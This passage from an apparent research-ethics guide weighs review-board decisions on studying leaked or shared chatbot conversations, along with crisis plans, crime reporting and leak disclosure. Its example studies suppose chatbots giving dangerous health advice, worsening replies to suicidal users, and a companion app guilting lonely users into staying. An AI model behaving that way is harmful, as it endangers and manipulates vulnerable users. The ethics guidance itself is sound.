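| Research question | How often does ChatGPT give dangerous health advice? | Do chatbots respond worse to suicidal users as their histories grow? | Does the app pressure users who try to leave? |
| Other sources | WildChat, but its models are old | Donated logs, but mostly from people who came to harm | Donated logs, but few of them |
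| Provenance | Shared links in the Internet Archive | A copy from the person who found an exposed database | A hacked file that a stranger posted on a criminal forum |
| Who could be hurt | Users with illnesses, and their relatives | Users in crisis, their families, the researchers | Users open to blackmail, the researchers |
| Data requested | 5,000 conversations | The full histories of 60,000 users | The whole file |
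| Safeguards | Redaction and a university server | Redaction and an encrypted computer without internet access | An encrypted computer |
| Publication and deletion | Quotations; the team keeps the data | Totals only; deletion after two years | Quotations; deletion on publication |

### Medical advice in shared links

The board would first object on scientific grounds that the archive can't show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice, because users choose which conversations to share. The study would have a clear use if the team instead used the archive to identify the kinds of dangerous advice ChatGPT has given, then put similar questions to current models to see whether they make the same mistakes.

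The board would then ask why the team needs to collect new data. WildChat's users consented, but its models are old. ShareChat is more recent and already redacted, so the team could use it instead of scraping. If the team has a good reason to scrape, it can easily document where the data came from.

The people most at risk are users whose illness, town and job together identify them. The board can protect most of them by making the sample smaller. A random sample of 400 answers would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one example of any given error that occurs in 1 per cent of the collection (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰). Doctors could read those answers, and the team could ask for more if the doctors were still finding new kinds of error at the end.

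The remaining conditions are routine. The team would run its software on its own machines, check the redaction by hand before the doctors see anything, and leave out conversations whose original links no longer open. It would publish invented questions that reproduce the errors, rather than quotations. *The Menlo Report* allows the team to keep the transcripts for a fixed period so that others can check the grading, after which the team would delete them.

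Most boards would probably approve this version, and some American ones would exempt it from review. A European team would also need a legal ground for using health data.

The decision could change if hardly any of the links still worked, because excluding the closed ones would leave the team with almost nothing to study. Reasonable boards would then disagree. One might treat a closed link as the user's refusal and tell the team to use WildChat instead. Another might allow the archived copies, since the operator may have closed the link rather than the user.

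### Suicidal users in an exposed database

This question matters more. *DelusionEval* has found such an effect for self-harm, but only in the conversations of 18 people with delusions. The histories in a database like Chat & Ask AI's could show whether it also occurs in a much broader group of users.

The main difficulty is where the data would come from. The operator has closed the database, so the team would have to get a copy from the person who discovered the leak. That would prolong an exposure that had apparently ended. The board might also reasonably ask why the discoverer still has a copy.

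The request also covers many more people than the team wants to study. Suppose one user in 300 had mentioned suicidal thoughts. The 60,000 histories would contain 200 such users, and the team's software would have to search everyone else's conversations to find them. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, researchers would open the private histories of about 600 people who had never mentioned suicidal thoughts.

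The safeguards in the application are good, and publishing only totals would keep readers from identifying users. However, long histories are hard to redact, and a second leak could reveal someone's suicide attempt to an employer or an abusive partner. American rules let a board waive consent only if the risk is minimal, and a board could hardly call this risk minimal. USENIX also expects a team to explain how it protected its members from distressing material and to let the most junior members decide what they can cope with.

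A board would probably refuse the proposal as submitted and suggest that the team approach the operator, which already holds the records. The operator could ask its customers for consent, or run the team's program on its own servers and return only totals. Dittrich and Kenneally accept that a service provider may sometimes stand in for its customers when researchers can't practicably ask them. The operator's agreement would be a weak basis for consent here, since the operator lost the customers' data and has an interest in the study's outcome.

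The operator's cooperation is therefore the fact most likely to change the decision. Without it, boards would disagree about a cut-down version in which a program counts the replies that mention a crisis line and nobody reads the conversations. A board that looks mainly at consequences might allow this if the researchers used a secure machine and deleted the conversations immediately afterward. A board that thinks users have a right to keep such conversations from strangers would still refuse, and the 2026 USENIX guidelines give it some reason to. The count would also fail to identify replies that mentioned a crisis line and then encouraged the user anyway.

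### A companion app's hacked database

The public has an interest in knowing whether a companion app makes lonely people feel guilty for leaving, but the researchers don't need stolen conversations to find out. They could invent 20 users who each say goodbye 50 times, which would give them 1,000 farewells without intruding on anyone. They could also vary what the users say to learn what prompts the app to pressure them. The team would need volunteers to learn how real users react.

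Nobody can confirm that the file is authentic. Boustead and Herr advise researchers to ask whether the people who took or passed on the data had a reason to alter it, and note that leakers may hide their identities and loyalties. Russian intelligence agencies, for example, published material stolen from American sports bodies and political parties through WikiLeaks, which made its source less obvious. Comparing several copies of the app's database might expose changes made after the theft, but not those the thief made before posting anything.

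The possible harm is also severe. Users of such apps type in sexual fantasies, and the file links those fantasies to accounts. The file may also contain sexual material about children, which could be illegal to hold in some countries. The researchers might have to pay a criminal for the data or offer something else in exchange, and they could attract threats. Encryption solves none of these problems, and the planned quotations would make users easier to find.

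Nearly every board would reject the proposal. The decision might change if a trustworthy custodian, such as a regulator or an established news organisation, held a verified copy of the leak that included the company's instructions to the chatbot. An instruction to make users feel guilty when they log off would be direct evidence of what the company intended. The team could study the instructions without seeing any conversations, and they would be the least data that could answer the question.

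Some boards would approve that narrower study because it exposes a company rather than its users. Others would say that the instructions still came from a crime and that test accounts are enough. The team would also have to consider where to publish, because NeurIPS bans work that builds on illegal activity.

### Finding someone in danger

A researcher may read in a transcript that the user has just taken an overdose. In an archive, the message is probably months or years old and has no name attached, so there may be nothing useful to do. But if the data comes from a service that is still leaking, the message could be an hour old, and there may still be time to help.

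Before anyone reads the transcripts, the board should require a plan for responding to signs that someone is in danger. The plan should name a clinician whom team members can reach the same day and who will judge whether the danger is recent, serious and credible. If it is, the team should normally give the operator the account number, because the operator may know how to contact the user.

Identifying the user from clues in the text should be the last resort, because the team may identify the wrong person. Police sent to the wrong house could badly frighten a stranger and reveal the user's crisis to them. A team that promises never to identify anyone also has to write any emergency exception into that promise, so the board can examine it in advance.

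For a database that has been closed for a year, the plan may be to do nothing about individual users. The board should still discuss it, because researchers who read such messages and can't help may need support.

### Finding evidence of a crime

Chatbot users write crime novels, play roles and test what a model will say, so a confession in a transcript is weak evidence of a crime. Dittrich and Kenneally add that it isn't a researcher's job to judge guilt or innocence. If research teams reported every mention of drugs or tax fraud, they would in effect be conducting a police search of people who had already lost their privacy in the leak.

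The law sometimes requires researchers to report what they find. According to the University of Wolverhampton's guide, failing to report terrorist activity is an offence in Britain, even if a researcher comes across it during a study. Some US states require every adult to report suspected child abuse. A board should therefore ask for legal advice on the reporting duties where the team works.

For other crimes, a sensible threshold would be a credible threat of serious violence or continuing abuse against someone the authorities could find. Images of child abuse need a separate rule. The team should stop at once and contact the authorities or a hotline, without copying the material to show a colleague. The Wolverhampton guide notes that each viewing counts as further abuse of the child.

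### Whether to tell the operator first

If the data is still exposed, the team should tell the operator before doing anything else. USENIX expects researchers to report a security flaw as soon as they discover it, and accepts a delay only if there are strong reasons why waiting is better for the people affected. Wanting to finish a download isn't one. The users are better off if the operator closes the database, even if that makes the study impossible.

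Reporting a leak doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. Ramadan and colleagues contacted 23 organisations about exposed pages and heard back from 11. Of the 2,000 flagged addresses they revisited, 38 per cent still opened after 75 days. A board could ask the team to set a deadline, after which the team would turn to a regulator or a body that coordinates these reports, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

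The operator might respond with a legal threat, so the researchers should speak to their university's lawyers before writing to it. They should also report dangerous chatbot behaviour to the model's developer, which may be a different company. In the study of suicidal users, the operator could close the database, but only the developer could retrain the model.

### Researchers without a board

Many people who study AI safety work for companies, for nonprofits or on their own, and may not be legally required to seek review. They can still pay a commercial review board to assess a study, or work with a university partner that can take the project to its own board. PoPETs also recognises specialist panels, such as the Tor Research Safety Board, which advises on studies of the Tor anonymity network.

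Publishers accept less than this. USENIX asks authors who have no access to a board to say so. NeurIPS allows an equivalent informal process, such as review by peers or an internal ethics panel, where no formal one exists for research with human participants. An internal panel at an AI company has a conflict of interest if the leaked conversations came from a competitor's chatbot, or if the company's own engineers could use them. Such a panel should include outsiders who can stop the project.

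Conference peer review comes too late to replace a board, because the team has already read the conversations by then. NeurIPS (2026) sends a paper to ethics reviewers mainly when its ordinary reviewers flag a concern, and the ordinary reviewers still make the decision. A researcher who posts results on a blog doesn't go through peer review at all.

Hantke and colleagues discuss two proposals for earlier scrutiny. Researchers could register their plans before starting, as medical researchers do, or submit them to "federated review boards", which would review the ethics of security research at an early stage. Such boards could also help universities, because ordinary boards often lack technical expertise. *The Menlo Report* warns that ordinary boards may wrongly exempt a risky project for that reason. If a board is unsure whether redaction would protect the users in a long transcript, it could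 ask a specialist to try to identify a few invented people from similar text before it decides.
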